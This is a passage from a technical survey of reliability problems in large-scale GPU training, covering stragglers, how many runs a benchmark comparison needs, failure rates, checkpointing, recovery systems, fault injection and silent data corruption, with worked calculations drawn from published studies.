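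A third cause was garbage collection, in which Python pauses a process to free unused memory. A pause can last hundreds of milliseconds, and each process pauses at a different time, so a job with more processes has more interrupted steps. ByteDance's engineers made all processes pause together every 500 steps, and a job with 128 data-parallel ranks ran 12.6% faster. They left this option off by default because a badly chosen interval can make a job run out of memory.

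Lin and colleagues found no clear link between a job's size and its slowdown, even though waiting for the slowest rank should hurt larger jobs more. They suggest this is because engineers watch and tune the largest jobs more carefully. Jobs with long sequences, which suffer most from uneven sequence lengths, also tend to be smaller. Many of the slowdowns didn't depend on chance. Within a slow job, most steps were slow by a similar amount, so profiling a few steps is usually enough to find the problem. A small test can reproduce an overloaded last stage or uneven sequences if it keeps the production data and the same layers on each stage.

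The study covers 56.4% of the GPU-hours in ByteDance's large jobs, because Lin and colleagues had to exclude jobs that kept failing or had unusable records. They say these exclusions may make stragglers look rarer and milder than they were.

### Slowdowns that come and go

*GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang and colleagues) studied temporary slowdowns in a shared cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs by submitting hundreds of small, identical training jobs as probes and inspecting a month of large production jobs.

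| Jobs | Number of jobs | Jobs that slowed down | Main cause | Mean length of slowdown | Mean delay to job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on 1 node (4 GPUs) | 392 | 6 (1.5%) | Competition for the CPU | 10 minutes | 12% |
| Probes on 4 nodes (8 GPUs) | 107 | 43 (40%) | Network congestion | 24 minutes | 15% |
| Production jobs on 512–1,024 GPUs | 27 | 16 (59%) | Network congestion | 72 minutes | 35% |

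Problems can also overlap. One job on 1,024 GPUs lost 80% of its speed to network congestion. An overheating GPU then slowed it further, to a tenth of its normal speed.

The risk rises with size, but less steeply than the formula predicts. If every group of four nodes had an independent 40% chance of slowing down, almost every job on 64 nodes would have slowed down. The comparison is rough because the probes and production jobs ran under different conditions. But the formula also treats each node's slowdowns as independent, while congestion on a shared link can slow many nodes at once.

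Network congestion mattered much more in the Greyhound study than at ByteDance, whose cluster ran only training jobs and had spare network capacity. The two studies also looked for different kinds of slowdown. Lin and colleagues point out that FALCON, an earlier version of Greyhound's analysis, missed slowdowns that affect most of a job's steps. For example, a pipeline with an overloaded last stage is slow from the start, so there is no drop in speed to detect.

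Greyhound is also the name of the detection software that Wu and colleagues built. It records each call to the communication library and works out how long each step takes from the repeating pattern of calls. When the step time jumps, the software compares groups of ranks that should be equally fast. It then pauses training for a few seconds to test the GPUs and links in the suspect groups. It classified 498 of the 499 probes correctly and slowed training by at most about 1%.

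Greyhound ignores changes in step time of less than 10% to avoid false alarms. This threshold makes sense for keeping a production job running, but a node that is 8% slow can ruin a test of a 1% improvement.

Newer monitoring hasn't removed the problem. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4,096-GPU job at Tencent lost about 23,758 GPU-hours, or 7% of its total, to random, hard-to-reproduce slowdowns. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $47,500.

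### How many runs a comparison needs

An engineer comparing two versions of the software has to tell a real speedup from this variation. A standard approximation for the number of runs is

runs of each version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same version and δ is the true speedup, both in percent. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level: if the versions are equally fast, the test has a 5% chance of finding a difference anyway. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real speedup.

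The table assumes that σ is 1% and that each run lasts half an hour on 16,384 GPUs.

| True speedup | Runs of each version | GPU-hours for both versions | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 | 32,768 | $65,536 |
| 1% | 16 | 262,144 | $524,288 |
| 0.5% | 63 | 1,032,192 | $2.06 million |

The formula applies when the engineer already knows σ. An engineer who has to estimate σ from the same runs needs about 4 runs of each version for a 3% speedup and about 17 for a 1% speedup.

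A 1% speedup saves more GPU time than 32 test runs use only if the training run would take more than 26 million GPU-hours, or about 67 days on the whole cluster. Many small improvements are therefore worth having, even though testing them at full scale would use more GPU time than they save. Kernels are much easier to compare. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) reports that the speed of a matrix multiplication on one GPU varied by only 0.04–0.10% over 50 runs, so one run of each version would be enough to detect a 1% difference.

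Removing slow nodes can greatly reduce the number of runs a test needs. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon reduced the variation in step time between runs from 20% to 1% by monitoring nodes and replacing slow ones. If those figures are standard deviations, detecting a 1% speedup would have taken about 6,300 runs of each version before the change and 16 afterwards. The average step time also fell from 17 to 10 seconds, a bigger gain than most software changes offer.

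Finding the slow nodes takes time too. Standard health checks can miss them, partly because NCCL reroutes data when a network adapter fails. At Amazon, fixing one such fault cut a job's step time from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds. If the fault had been present only while engineers tested a new version, it could have hidden a 3% speedup. Amazon found that two-node tests lasting one to two hours reveal most communication faults. Testing 16,384 GPUs this way would use at least 16,384 GPU-hours, twice as many as running a job on the full cluster for half an hour. Amazon tests only nodes that have behaved suspiciously or just come back from repair.

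### Averaging over steps and alternating versions

A longer run gives a more precise average, but only up to a point. If the variation between steps is independent of the variation between runs, then

variance of a run's average = σ_run² + σ_step²/m

where σ_run is the standard deviation caused by conditions that last for the whole run, such as which nodes it gets, σ_step is the standard deviation between steps, and m is the number of steps.

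The step times that Golden and colleagues report imply a σ_step of roughly 6%. If σ_run is 1%, detecting a 1% speedup takes about 72 runs of each version with 10 steps per run, 18 with 300 steps and 16 with 3,000. Making each run ten times longer than 300 steps therefore saves only two runs of each version. This calculation treats steps as independent, but real steps are less so, because a slowdown that lasts 72 minutes can cover an entire half-hour test.

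Computation times vary even when the set-up is identical. *A Readiness-Driven Runtime for Pipeline-Parallel Training under Runtime Variability* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports 300 repetitions of a training procedure with the same model, data, hardware and settings. For some computations, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile times was still 73% of the median. These were individual operations, and the average over a whole run would vary much less.

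Exposing both versions to the same conditions helps more. *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) describes a method for running two programs side by side in one cloud virtual machine, so that outside interference affects both. Two full-size training jobs can't share a cluster like this, but one job can alternate between versions every few steps. Both versions then use the same nodes at almost the same time, and most of σ_run cancels out.

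Suppose a half-hour run has 300 steps, divided into short blocks that alternate between the versions. If σ_step is 3% and the slower variation cancels out, the run can detect a speedup of about 1% with 80% power. If σ_step is 6%, the smallest speedup it can reliably detect is about 2%. On 16,384 GPUs, the run would cost $16,384 instead of $524,288. The order of the blocks should be random, so that regular events such as garbage collection don't always fall on the same version.

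Alternating between versions works only if the job can switch quickly. Some communication changes can be switched this quickly. Ferrero and colleagues built a prototype that replaces a collective's schedule in about 12 milliseconds without stopping training, although they tested it on only eight GPUs. Changing the degree of pipeline parallelism is harder because the job has to move layers and optimizer state between GPUs, which usually means a restart. Alternating also doesn't suit changes with delayed effects, such as a memory leak that slows the job hours later.

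Engineers can test software that responds to stragglers by creating the same slowdowns in runs with and without it. Wu and colleagues tested Greyhound this way on 256 GPUs, using a schedule of 12 artificial slowdowns. The job completed 29.8 steps per minute with Greyhound and 18.9 without it. Engineers can also replay measured stragglers in an emulator.

Sometimes which version is faster depends on network conditions. In *Network Contention-Aware Dynamic Optimizer for Accelerator Collective Communication*, Bisht, Kosar and colleagues (2026) compared NCCL's default settings with alternatives on a 25-gigabit network. The defaults were close to the best on a quiet network, but other settings were 3–52% faster when competing traffic was heavy. Bisht and colleagues also warn that a tuner that tests settings during training can pick one because of brief congestion and keep it after the congestion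 has cleared. An engineer therefore needs to compare versions under the range of network conditions the production job will meet, because more runs on a quiet cluster won't show which version is faster on a busy one.

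## Hardware failures, checkpoints and the testing of recovery software

A synchronous job slows down when it has a straggler and usually stops when a GPU fails outright. Most recovery software runs only when something breaks, so an engineer who has changed it must wait for a failure or cause one to test the change.

### How often a job fails

A single GPU is quite reliable. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a typical mean time between failures of 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about ten years. A job that depends on thousands of GPUs has a much shorter mean time to failure (MTTF).

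Suppose each GPU, together with its share of the node and network, fails at a constant average rate λ. It survives for t hours with probability e^(−λt). If failures are independent, all N GPUs survive with probability e^(−Nλt). The whole job therefore fails like one machine with a rate of Nλ, and

MTTF = 1 / (N × λ)

Doubling the number of GPUs halves the MTTF. The average number of GPU-hours per failure, 1/λ, allows a comparison between jobs of different sizes.

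Kokolis and colleagues measured a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs on Meta's research clusters. They projected 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for 131,072. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta confirmed or suspected a hardware problem in about 78% of them. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. They expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs.

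| Job | GPUs | Time between failures | GPU-hours per failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta research jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 | Measured |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | Measured |
| Later Meta job | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | Measured |
| Meta research clusters, scaled up | 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 29,000 | Projected |
| Meta research clusters, scaled up | 131,072 | 14 minutes | 31,000 | Projected |
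| Meta at 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | Estimated |

Dividing the 7.9-hour measurement by 16 to scale it to 16,384 GPUs would give about 30 minutes, far less than the projected 1.8 hours or the 3.1 hours of Llama 3. The failure rate per GPU clearly differs between clusters, and engineers can lower it. Faulty GPU computation was once the main cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, but it fell to fourth place after Meta fixed particular faults and removed malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively.

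At that job's failure rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes, so the 18-minute estimate assumes a much higher rate. The 1/N rule is only approximate, because a software bug can stop a job of any size and a broken switch can cut off many nodes at once.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but so does repeating the work since the last one. If each save pauses training for δ minutes and the job saves every τ minutes, saving takes up about δ/τ of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval, so a job with an MTTF of M repeats τ/2 minutes of work every M minutes. The share of time lost is roughly

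δ/τ + τ/(2M)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives Young's formula for the best interval:

τ = √(2δM)

The table applies it to a one-minute save. The last two rows replace the rough estimate with an exact calculation for failures that arrive at a constant average rate. With a restart time of R, the share of time spent on useful work is τ / [M × e^(R/M) × (e^((τ+δ)/M) − 1)].

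| | M = 3.1 hours | M = 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval from Young's formula | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time lost, rough estimate | 10% | 38% |
| Time lost, exact | 10% | 33% |
| Time lost, exact, with 10-minute restarts | 15% | 67% |

With a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 3.1 hours, the choice of checkpoint interval hardly matters. *FFTrainer* reports that large jobs typically save every 30 minutes, and at that interval a job would lose about 11% of its time instead of 10%. With an MTTF of 14 minutes, however, only about one attempt in nine would run for 30 minutes and then last long enough to finish saving a checkpoint.

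The approximation becomes less accurate when M is not much longer than the other times, because it allows for at most one failure per interval and none during a restart. If an engineer adds ten minutes of restarting to each 14-minute cycle, the estimated loss is 109%, which is impossible. The exact calculation avoids this problem, but it still treats failures as independent. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, seven hosts caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors, so after one failure, another can be more likely until engineers find the bad machine.

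A faster save helps in every case. Many systems now copy the training state to the node's main memory and write it to storage in the background, so training pauses only for the copy. ByteDance's system saves at every step with less than 0.9% overhead, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). For these systems, Young's formula can recommend an unrealistically short interval. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives a save time of 50 milliseconds for a Meta cluster whose failure rates imply an interruption about every half hour. The formula gives an interval of 14 seconds, but the cluster saves every 250 seconds. The 50 milliseconds presumably cover only the pause, and writing the data to storage takes longer.

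### Restarting 100,000 GPUs

Once checkpoints can be saved quickly, restarts take up more of a job's time than saving does. Salpekar and colleagues timed each part of a restart at several job sizes. Connecting all the ranks took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Finding a replacement node could take up to five minutes, although keeping a few nodes on standby greatly reduced this. The first step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the job had to compile code and load data again. Some of these times vary a lot between restarts, but repeating the measurements at full size was too expensive.

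A restart took up to ten minutes in total. With a failure every 18 minutes, a job would have eight minutes left for training, or 44% of the time. This figure is optimistic because it doesn't count the time the job spends repeating steps.

Salpekar and colleagues therefore built a system that doesn't restart the whole job. It divides the cluster into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, each of which trains a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the other 11 continue. To rejoin, the repaired replica copies the current model from a healthy one while the others compute the next step. The repaired replica contributes a gradient of zero to that step, receives the combined gradient and makes the same update as the rest. Suppose that for each failure the whole job stalls for three minutes, trains at eleven-twelfths of full speed for seven and trains at full speed for eight.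 It then does about 80% of the work it would have done in those 18 minutes without a failure.

*SPARe* (2026) presents a design that adds redundant computation so that a training job can lose many groups of GPUs before it needs a full restart. In theory, one configuration with 20-fold redundancy could survive 426 failures on average, but it would need 2.8 times the usual computation. The extra computation is worthwhile only for a job that would otherwise spend less than about 36% of its time on useful work.

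### The exposure limit

Suppose an engineer changes the recovery software and waits for real failures to test it. To see k failures of one kind, the job needs on average

GPU-hours = k / λ

where λ is now the rate of that kind of failure per GPU-hour. The number of GPUs doesn't appear in the formula. A larger cluster shortens the wait, but it uses the same number of GPU-hours.

Salpekar and colleagues classified 678 interruptions of the 32,000-GPU job. Their counts and the job's overall failure rate show roughly how long it takes for one failure of a particular type to occur.

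| Cause | Interruptions | GPU-hours per failure | Wait on 1,024 GPUs | Wait on 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 365,000 | 15 days | 22 hours |
| Network switch or cable | 36 | 1.6 million | 64 days | 4 days |
| Cooling system | 2 | 28 million | 3 years | 72 days |

At $2 per GPU-hour, these waits cost about $730,000, $3.1 million and $57 million. The last figure is very uncertain because it rests on only two failures. The cluster can do useful training in the meantime, so the money isn't wasted, but the engineer still has to wait.

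One successful recovery also proves little. To be 95% confident that the software recovers from at least 99% of failures, an engineer needs 299 successful recoveries in a row. At the overall failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, waiting for 299 natural failures would take about 25 million GPU-hours. If the engineer can cause each failure deliberately in a ten-minute test on 64 GPUs, 299 tests take about 3,200 GPU-hours and cost $6,400. The 95% confidence then applies only to the kinds of failure tested.

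Overlapping failures are different, because their frequency per GPU-hour depends on how many machines are running at once. If there is one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours and recovery takes ten minutes, 1,000 GPUs have a failure every 30 hours on average, and a second failure arrives during only about 0.6% of recoveries. That happens about once every seven and a half months, or once in 5.4 million GPU-hours. On 100,000 GPUs, a second failure arrives during 43% of recoveries, which is about once every 42 minutes, or once in 70,000 GPU-hours.

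Cascading failures can also take many machines to reproduce. One power or network fault may stop hundreds of nodes, and a small test cluster may not contain the component those nodes share.

### Causing failures on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure, for instance by killing a process or switching off a network port. Engineers don't have to wait for a failure to occur naturally, and they can repeat the same failure with two versions of the software.

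A test that costs a few dollars on eight GPUs can find some expensive mistakes. In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) killed one worker process in each of eight kinds of distributed job, and six of the jobs halted completely. In those six, the surviving ranks waited about 600 seconds, PyTorch's default timeout, before reporting an error. When Aljbab and Barrak set the timeout to 30 seconds in one of these jobs, the ranks detected the failure after 30 seconds, but setting it through the NCCL_TIMEOUT environment variable had no effect. On 16,384 GPUs, the longer timeout would waste about 2,600 more GPU-hours per failure than the shorter one.

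Aljbab and Barrak also compared ways of saving the training state and tested two simultaneous crashes and three crashes 30 seconds apart. In one data-parallel job, saving to disk slowed training by 0.5%, and keeping a copy in another worker's memory slowed it by 3.8%. With other parallelism schemes, keeping the copy in memory slowed training by up to 176%, so an engineer can't choose a method by testing only one scheme.

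Aljbab and Barrak's results provide much less evidence about recovery itself. Among 133 workable combinations of job, recovery method and failure pattern, they observed the job recovering or continuing in only 10. In the halting jobs, the timeout killed the surviving processes before they could recover. They estimated restore times for the other combinations from the amount of data and the bandwidth. In separate tests, real restores took 20–120% longer than such estimates. Each rank also had at most 2.7 GB of state to restore, so the absolute times don't apply to frontier models.

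Larger injection campaigns can test whether software finds the right machine to replace. Salpekar and colleagues caused about 1,500 failures in dozens of jobs, each with hundreds of GPUs. Their diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases and otherwise gave a short list of possible servers that included it. This many tests give a fairly precise success rate for the failures injected. No single test needed the full cluster.

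The restart system for 98,000 GPUs needed a full-scale test. Salpekar and colleagues killed one of the 12 replicas and expected the job to stall for about a minute and a half, but it stalled for about three minutes. A bug that reconfigured the communication unnecessarily added 45 seconds. A power smoother, which prevents abrupt changes in the cluster's power use, added another 45 seconds because the failure had made all 98,000 GPUs stop at once. A test on a few hundred GPUs could have found the bug, but it would probably have missed the effect of the power smoother.

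When the replica rejoined, the job stalled for another 100 seconds. The two measured stalls total about 4 minutes and 40 seconds, which would give an effective training time of about 72%. The reported three-minute stall and 80% effective training time seem to include the expected benefit of fixing both problems. Salpekar and colleagues planned to confirm the fixes when 100,000 GPUs became available again. Half an hour on that cluster costs about $98,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and this test covered only one kind of failure.

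Continuing with fewer replicas also changes how much data the model sees in each step, so engineers have to check that it still learns well. Salpekar and colleagues tested this with much smaller models on 256 GPUs. They repeatedly removed up to three replicas at a time and found no lasting effect on the models' quality. They acknowledge that these results may not hold at full scale. Checking would require training a frontier model twice, which almost nobody can afford.

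### Keeping a job alive when a link fails

Some failures don't require a restart. If a network port fails but the GPUs at both ends still work, the data can take another route. NCCL normally aborts the job when a connection fails for too long. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes VCCL, a modified version of NCCL that prepares a backup connection for each GPU through a second network port. When the main connection fails, the sender and receiver agree on the last piece of data that arrived, and the transfer continues from there.

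Zhang and colleagues tested VCCL's switch to a backup connection by turning off a port for 15 seconds. The transfer stopped for about ten seconds while the hardware retried the same port, then continued over the backup. They kept this delay because about half of the short link failures in their clusters end within seconds. When the port came back, VCCL returned to the main connection.

They then used VCCL in production on a cluster of 24,000 GPUs. After they turned on the backup connections in October 2025, the GPU time lost to link failures fell by nearly 90%. An earlier change to part of the network had reduced it by about 30%. This is much stronger evidence than a 15-second test because it includes unplanned link failures. However, it compares different months, and the number of link failures may also have changed. The cluster also consists of smaller clusters of 3,000 to 4,000 GPUs, so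 the result doesn't show how VCCL would behave in a single 24,000-GPU job.

A backup port can become a bottleneck if it has to carry a failed port's traffic as well as its own. In *R2CC*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) spread the traffic over all the ports that still work. When they disabled one of a server's eight network cards in a test with 32 GPUs, training slowed by less than 1.1%. They used simulation for clusters of up to 1,024 GPUs.

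The savings from these methods depend on the cluster. In one cluster that Zhang and colleagues studied, links caused more failures than GPUs did, but switches and cables caused only 5.3% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

### Tapes of simulated failures

Engineers can also apply an artificial history of failures to a real but smaller training run. Google did this for Decoupled DiLoCo, a method that divides a cluster into several "learners". Each learner trains its own copy of the model and regularly exchanges parts of it with a central program. This program doesn't wait for slow or broken learners, so a failure interrupts only one learner.

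*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calls each artificial history of failures a tape. A program draws the number of chips that fail at each step from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a constant average rate. It removes the group of chips around each failed one and draws a random time for the group's return. The training run then loses the corresponding share of its batch. This let Google imitate failures on more than a million chips while using only thousands.

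With 1.2 million simulated chips and one failure per chip per year, a failure occurred about every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners kept 88% of the cluster's time productive. Ordinary data parallelism kept 58% productive if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and 27% if it couldn't. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tasks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 with data parallelism.

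The tapes are good evidence that the model can still learn when learners keep disappearing. The productivity figures are less certain, because they depend on the simulation's assumptions. The simulation assumes one failure per chip per year, which is deliberately harsh, at roughly three to ten times the rate of Meta's large jobs. But it also assumes that the cluster can reorganize itself in tens of seconds, whereas Meta's 98,000-GPU job took about three minutes to continue without a failed replica.

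### Deciding how many spares to keep

After a machine fails, a job can restart quickly only if a spare machine is available. Otherwise it has to wait for a repair, but keeping too many spares leaves GPUs idle. Testing different numbers of spares would take a large cluster and enough time for machines to fail and come back from repair, so Quirk and colleagues calculated how many to keep.

Researchers modelled a Meta cluster of 1,024 racks, each with 72 GPUs in 36 trays. In the model, a tray fails on average once in 20,000 hours, other faults stop a whole rack once in 10,000 hours, and a repair takes a day. Detecting a failure takes 60 seconds and restarting the job takes six minutes. Keeping only whole racks as spares required 8.6% of the racks. Leaving eight GPUs idle in every rack meant that most failures didn't disable the rack, which reduced the share of racks needed as spares to 1.4%.

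Both options kept the cluster productive for 68–69% of its total GPU time. The option with idle GPUs in each rack still produced about 2% more output, because the working GPUs could use the power that the idle ones didn't need. In a comparison that ignored power and the speed advantage of large groups of GPUs, smaller groups without internal spares were best under most conditions. A test that measured only job recovery speed would therefore have favoured the wrong design.

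Quirk and colleagues checked their equations against Meta's simulator, and the productive shares differed by less than 1%. The equations are therefore a good substitute for the simulator, but because both used the same assumptions, the comparison doesn't show that the failure and repair rates are right. *AIReSim* (2026) presents another simulator for planning spares, which includes systematic failures as well as random ones.

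### Failures that injectors leave out

An injector can produce only the failures that its designers have thought of and know how to imitate. Aljbab and Barrak's injector kills processes, so it leaves out slow nodes and silent data corruption (SDC), in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *R2CC* covers failures between nodes, but not failed GPUs or broken links inside a node. Google's tapes contain random failures of single chips, but not failures of many chips from a shared cause, such as a power fault.

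The software that is supposed to handle failures can also fail. In *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026), Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues examined 72,550 repair tickets from a large operator's AI platform. They divided the platform into four layers: hardware, firmware, management software, and the software that schedules jobs and repairs. In 49% of the tickets, the problem crossed from one layer to another. Tickets that involved all four layers took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for those that involved only one.

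The operator's test plans mostly checked one layer at a time. Kulkarni and colleagues mapped the known paths by which a fault can spread and found that the plans for three generations of hardware covered only 20–25% of them. The plan with 459 tests covered about the same share as the one with 233. By their calculation, 9 to 12 well-chosen tests that cross layers would cover every mapped path. Choosing cross-layer tests at random took only a few more, so most of the benefit came from crossing layers rather than from choosing the tests carefully.

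They ran four of these tests on real hardware, and each confirmed the path on the map. In one, they imitated a circuit board fault that made some sensors disappear instead of reporting bad values. The health checker examined only the sensors it could read, so it raised no alarm. An injector that sent the checker an abnormal temperature would have missed this problem, because the checker would have had a value to examine.

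Testing every path in such a map would still miss some failures. Kulkarni and colleagues built the first map from past tickets, and included a path only if its two components appeared together in at least 50 tickets. They list several failures that the map could miss because none had occurred before, such as firmware updates that interfere with each other and manufacturing defects that affect many parts at once. A larger cluster would give such failures more chances to appear, but engineers can't write tests for failures that nobody has imagined.

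## Hardware that computes wrong answers without an error

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when a faulty chip returns a wrong number without raising an error. The failures described so far stop the job or slow it down, which alerts engineers to a problem, but SDC gives no such warning. Software that detects SDC is hard to test because the errors are rare. SDC can also spoil the test of any other change because its symptoms look like a software bug.

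### Why a defect shows up only sometimes

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces lasting faults to manufacturing defects that escape factory tests, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. Some of these faults leave a point in the circuit stuck at 0 or 1. A point stuck at 0 can cause an error only when its correct value is 1, so the chip may pass a test with one set of numbers and fail with another.

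Other faults delay a signal. A chip reads each result at a fixed moment in its clock cycle, and if the signal arrives late, the chip reads the wrong value. A worn connection may be fast enough in a light test but too slow at another temperature, voltage or clock speed.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a GPU at ByteDance that multiplied matrices incorrectly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Even for those inputs, its results were usually correct. When they trained a small model on it 50 times with identical settings, only one run differed from the others. If one in 50 is the true rate, an engineer would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error again.

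How often a faulty node makes errors also depends on its load. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on nodes with real faults. When they compared one node's results with a healthy node's once per step, they found errors at every step. Comparing results several times within each layer kept the accelerators less busy, so the same node rarely made errors.

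Testing each chip on delivery doesn't catch every faulty one. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal.

### How one wrong gradient reaches every rank

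Suppose 128 copies of a model each compute a gradient of 0.01 for some parameter, but a fault turns one of these values into 1.28 million. The average becomes about 10,000, and the all-reduce delivers it to every copy. All the copies make the same wrong update and stay identical, so comparing them afterwards doesn't expose the fault. If the wrong value is NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0), the sum becomes NaN too.

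Most training software limits large gradients by clipping them. When the norm of the gradient (its overall length) exceeds a threshold τ, the software computes

clipped gradient = gradient × τ / norm

If the gradient clipping threshold is 1 and a wrong value raises the gradient norm to 10,000, clipping shrinks the wrong value to about 1, but it also shrinks every correct value 10,000-fold. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that if the norm overflows to infinity, the clipped gradient is zero. That step's work on thousands of GPUs is then wasted, and the optimizer updates the parameters using only its averages from earlier steps.

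Smaller errors don't always have a lasting effect. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the parameter gradients did little harm, partly because averaging over N copies of the model divides an error in one copy by N. Errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients that one layer passes back to another, did more damage because they affected other calculations on the same GPU before any averaging.

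### How often it happens

Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to SDC, in a report published in 2024. Google estimated in its first report on its Gemini models, from December 2023, that an SDC event affected training every week or two. Ma and colleagues cite both figures. Only Meta's comes with a number of GPUs, so it is the one that gives a rate:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours / 6 events ≈ 3.5 million GPU-hours per event

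Observing ten natural events would therefore take about 35 million GPU-hours, or $71 million at $2 per GPU-hour. As with other rare failures, a larger cluster reduces the wait but not the GPU-hours needed. On 16,384 GPUs, an event would occur every nine days on average, and on 1,024 GPUs every five months.

The true rate is probably higher, because Meta's count includes only events that interrupted the job and that engineers traced to SDC. Lei and colleagues ran a detector called AEGIS during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 SDC incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, so counting only visible failures would have given a rate of one per 12 million GPU-hours instead of one per 1.9 million.

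The rate is also not constant. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of the period and 5 in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. Several incidents can come from the same GPU, so ten incidents may represent fewer than ten different faults.

When an event causes visible trouble, engineers usually suspect the software first. In one case that Zheng and colleagues describe, a wrong value in the routing of tokens to experts made correct code later in the program fail with an error about mismatched array sizes. In another, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two, behaved normally in the next two, and jumped again in four of the last six, at different steps. If an engineer had been testing a new communication setting in the first two runs and had removed it for the next two, the setting would have appeared to cause the jumps.

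### What wrong answers do to a model

Ma and colleagues took 15 faulty nodes that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service, paired each with a healthy node, and trained identical models on both. The software made healthy nodes produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference was a hardware error. To see where errors arose, they copied the correct values to the faulty node after each comparison, so that one error couldn't cause the next.

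When Ma and colleagues compared the outputs of individual parts of the model, three nodes showed no errors, while the worst had errors in 2.9% of the values from the attention computation. Some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of its size.

The models then trained for 2,500 steps without corrections. The loss was almost the same as on the healthy nodes, but the parameters gradually drifted apart. They drifted at similar speeds on most nodes, even though some nodes made far more errors than others, so drift alone is a poor measure of how serious a fault is. When the nodes fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, the answers usually differed no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one task the loss jumped on three nodes. Two of the models recovered, while the third,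 whose loss jumped near the end of training, finished with an accuracy of zero instead of 91%.

These are real faults, but each model trained on a single node, so the study doesn't show how errors spread through a large job. A later study on faulty hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, links the damage to how stable the training is and reports NaNs when training larger models.

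Researchers have to inject faults if they want to study more than occur naturally or choose which ones occur. Altenbernd and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU and flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, had a measurable effect. Errors in the backward pass were much more harmful than errors in the forward pass. When faults occurred every 100 steps on average and lasted one to five steps, each set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Faults naturally occur far less often, so this result doesn't predict how much progress a real job would lose.

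Tyagi and colleagues modelled permanent faults instead. They simulated defects in the circuits of an H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained small GPT-2 models on 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete runs, reproducing these patterns on one rank. Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, ended with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) within 1% of normal. Faults that occurred in 1% of steps or fewer did not measurably worsen perplexity, but faults that occurred in 5% of steps did.

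In some of the runs that went wrong, the loss jumped and recovered, or jumped repeatedly until training failed. In others, it settled slightly too high without any NaN, or looked normal while the parameters drifted. A crash wastes time, but engineers at least notice it. The number format made a large difference to how many runs crashed and how many finished with a changed perplexity. With the 16-bit format FP16, 17% of runs of the smaller model crashed and 11% finished with a perplexity more than 1% from normal. With the 8-bit format FP8, 42% crashed but only 0.5% finished with such a change.

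Real errors often look different from the ones researchers inject. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated stuck points in a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates, which took more than three million simulator-hours. About half of the 600 million wrong values were zero, and only 1% were NaN or infinite. Of the rest, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit. Exponent bits were the least likely to flip, and errors tended to recur at regular positions in memory.

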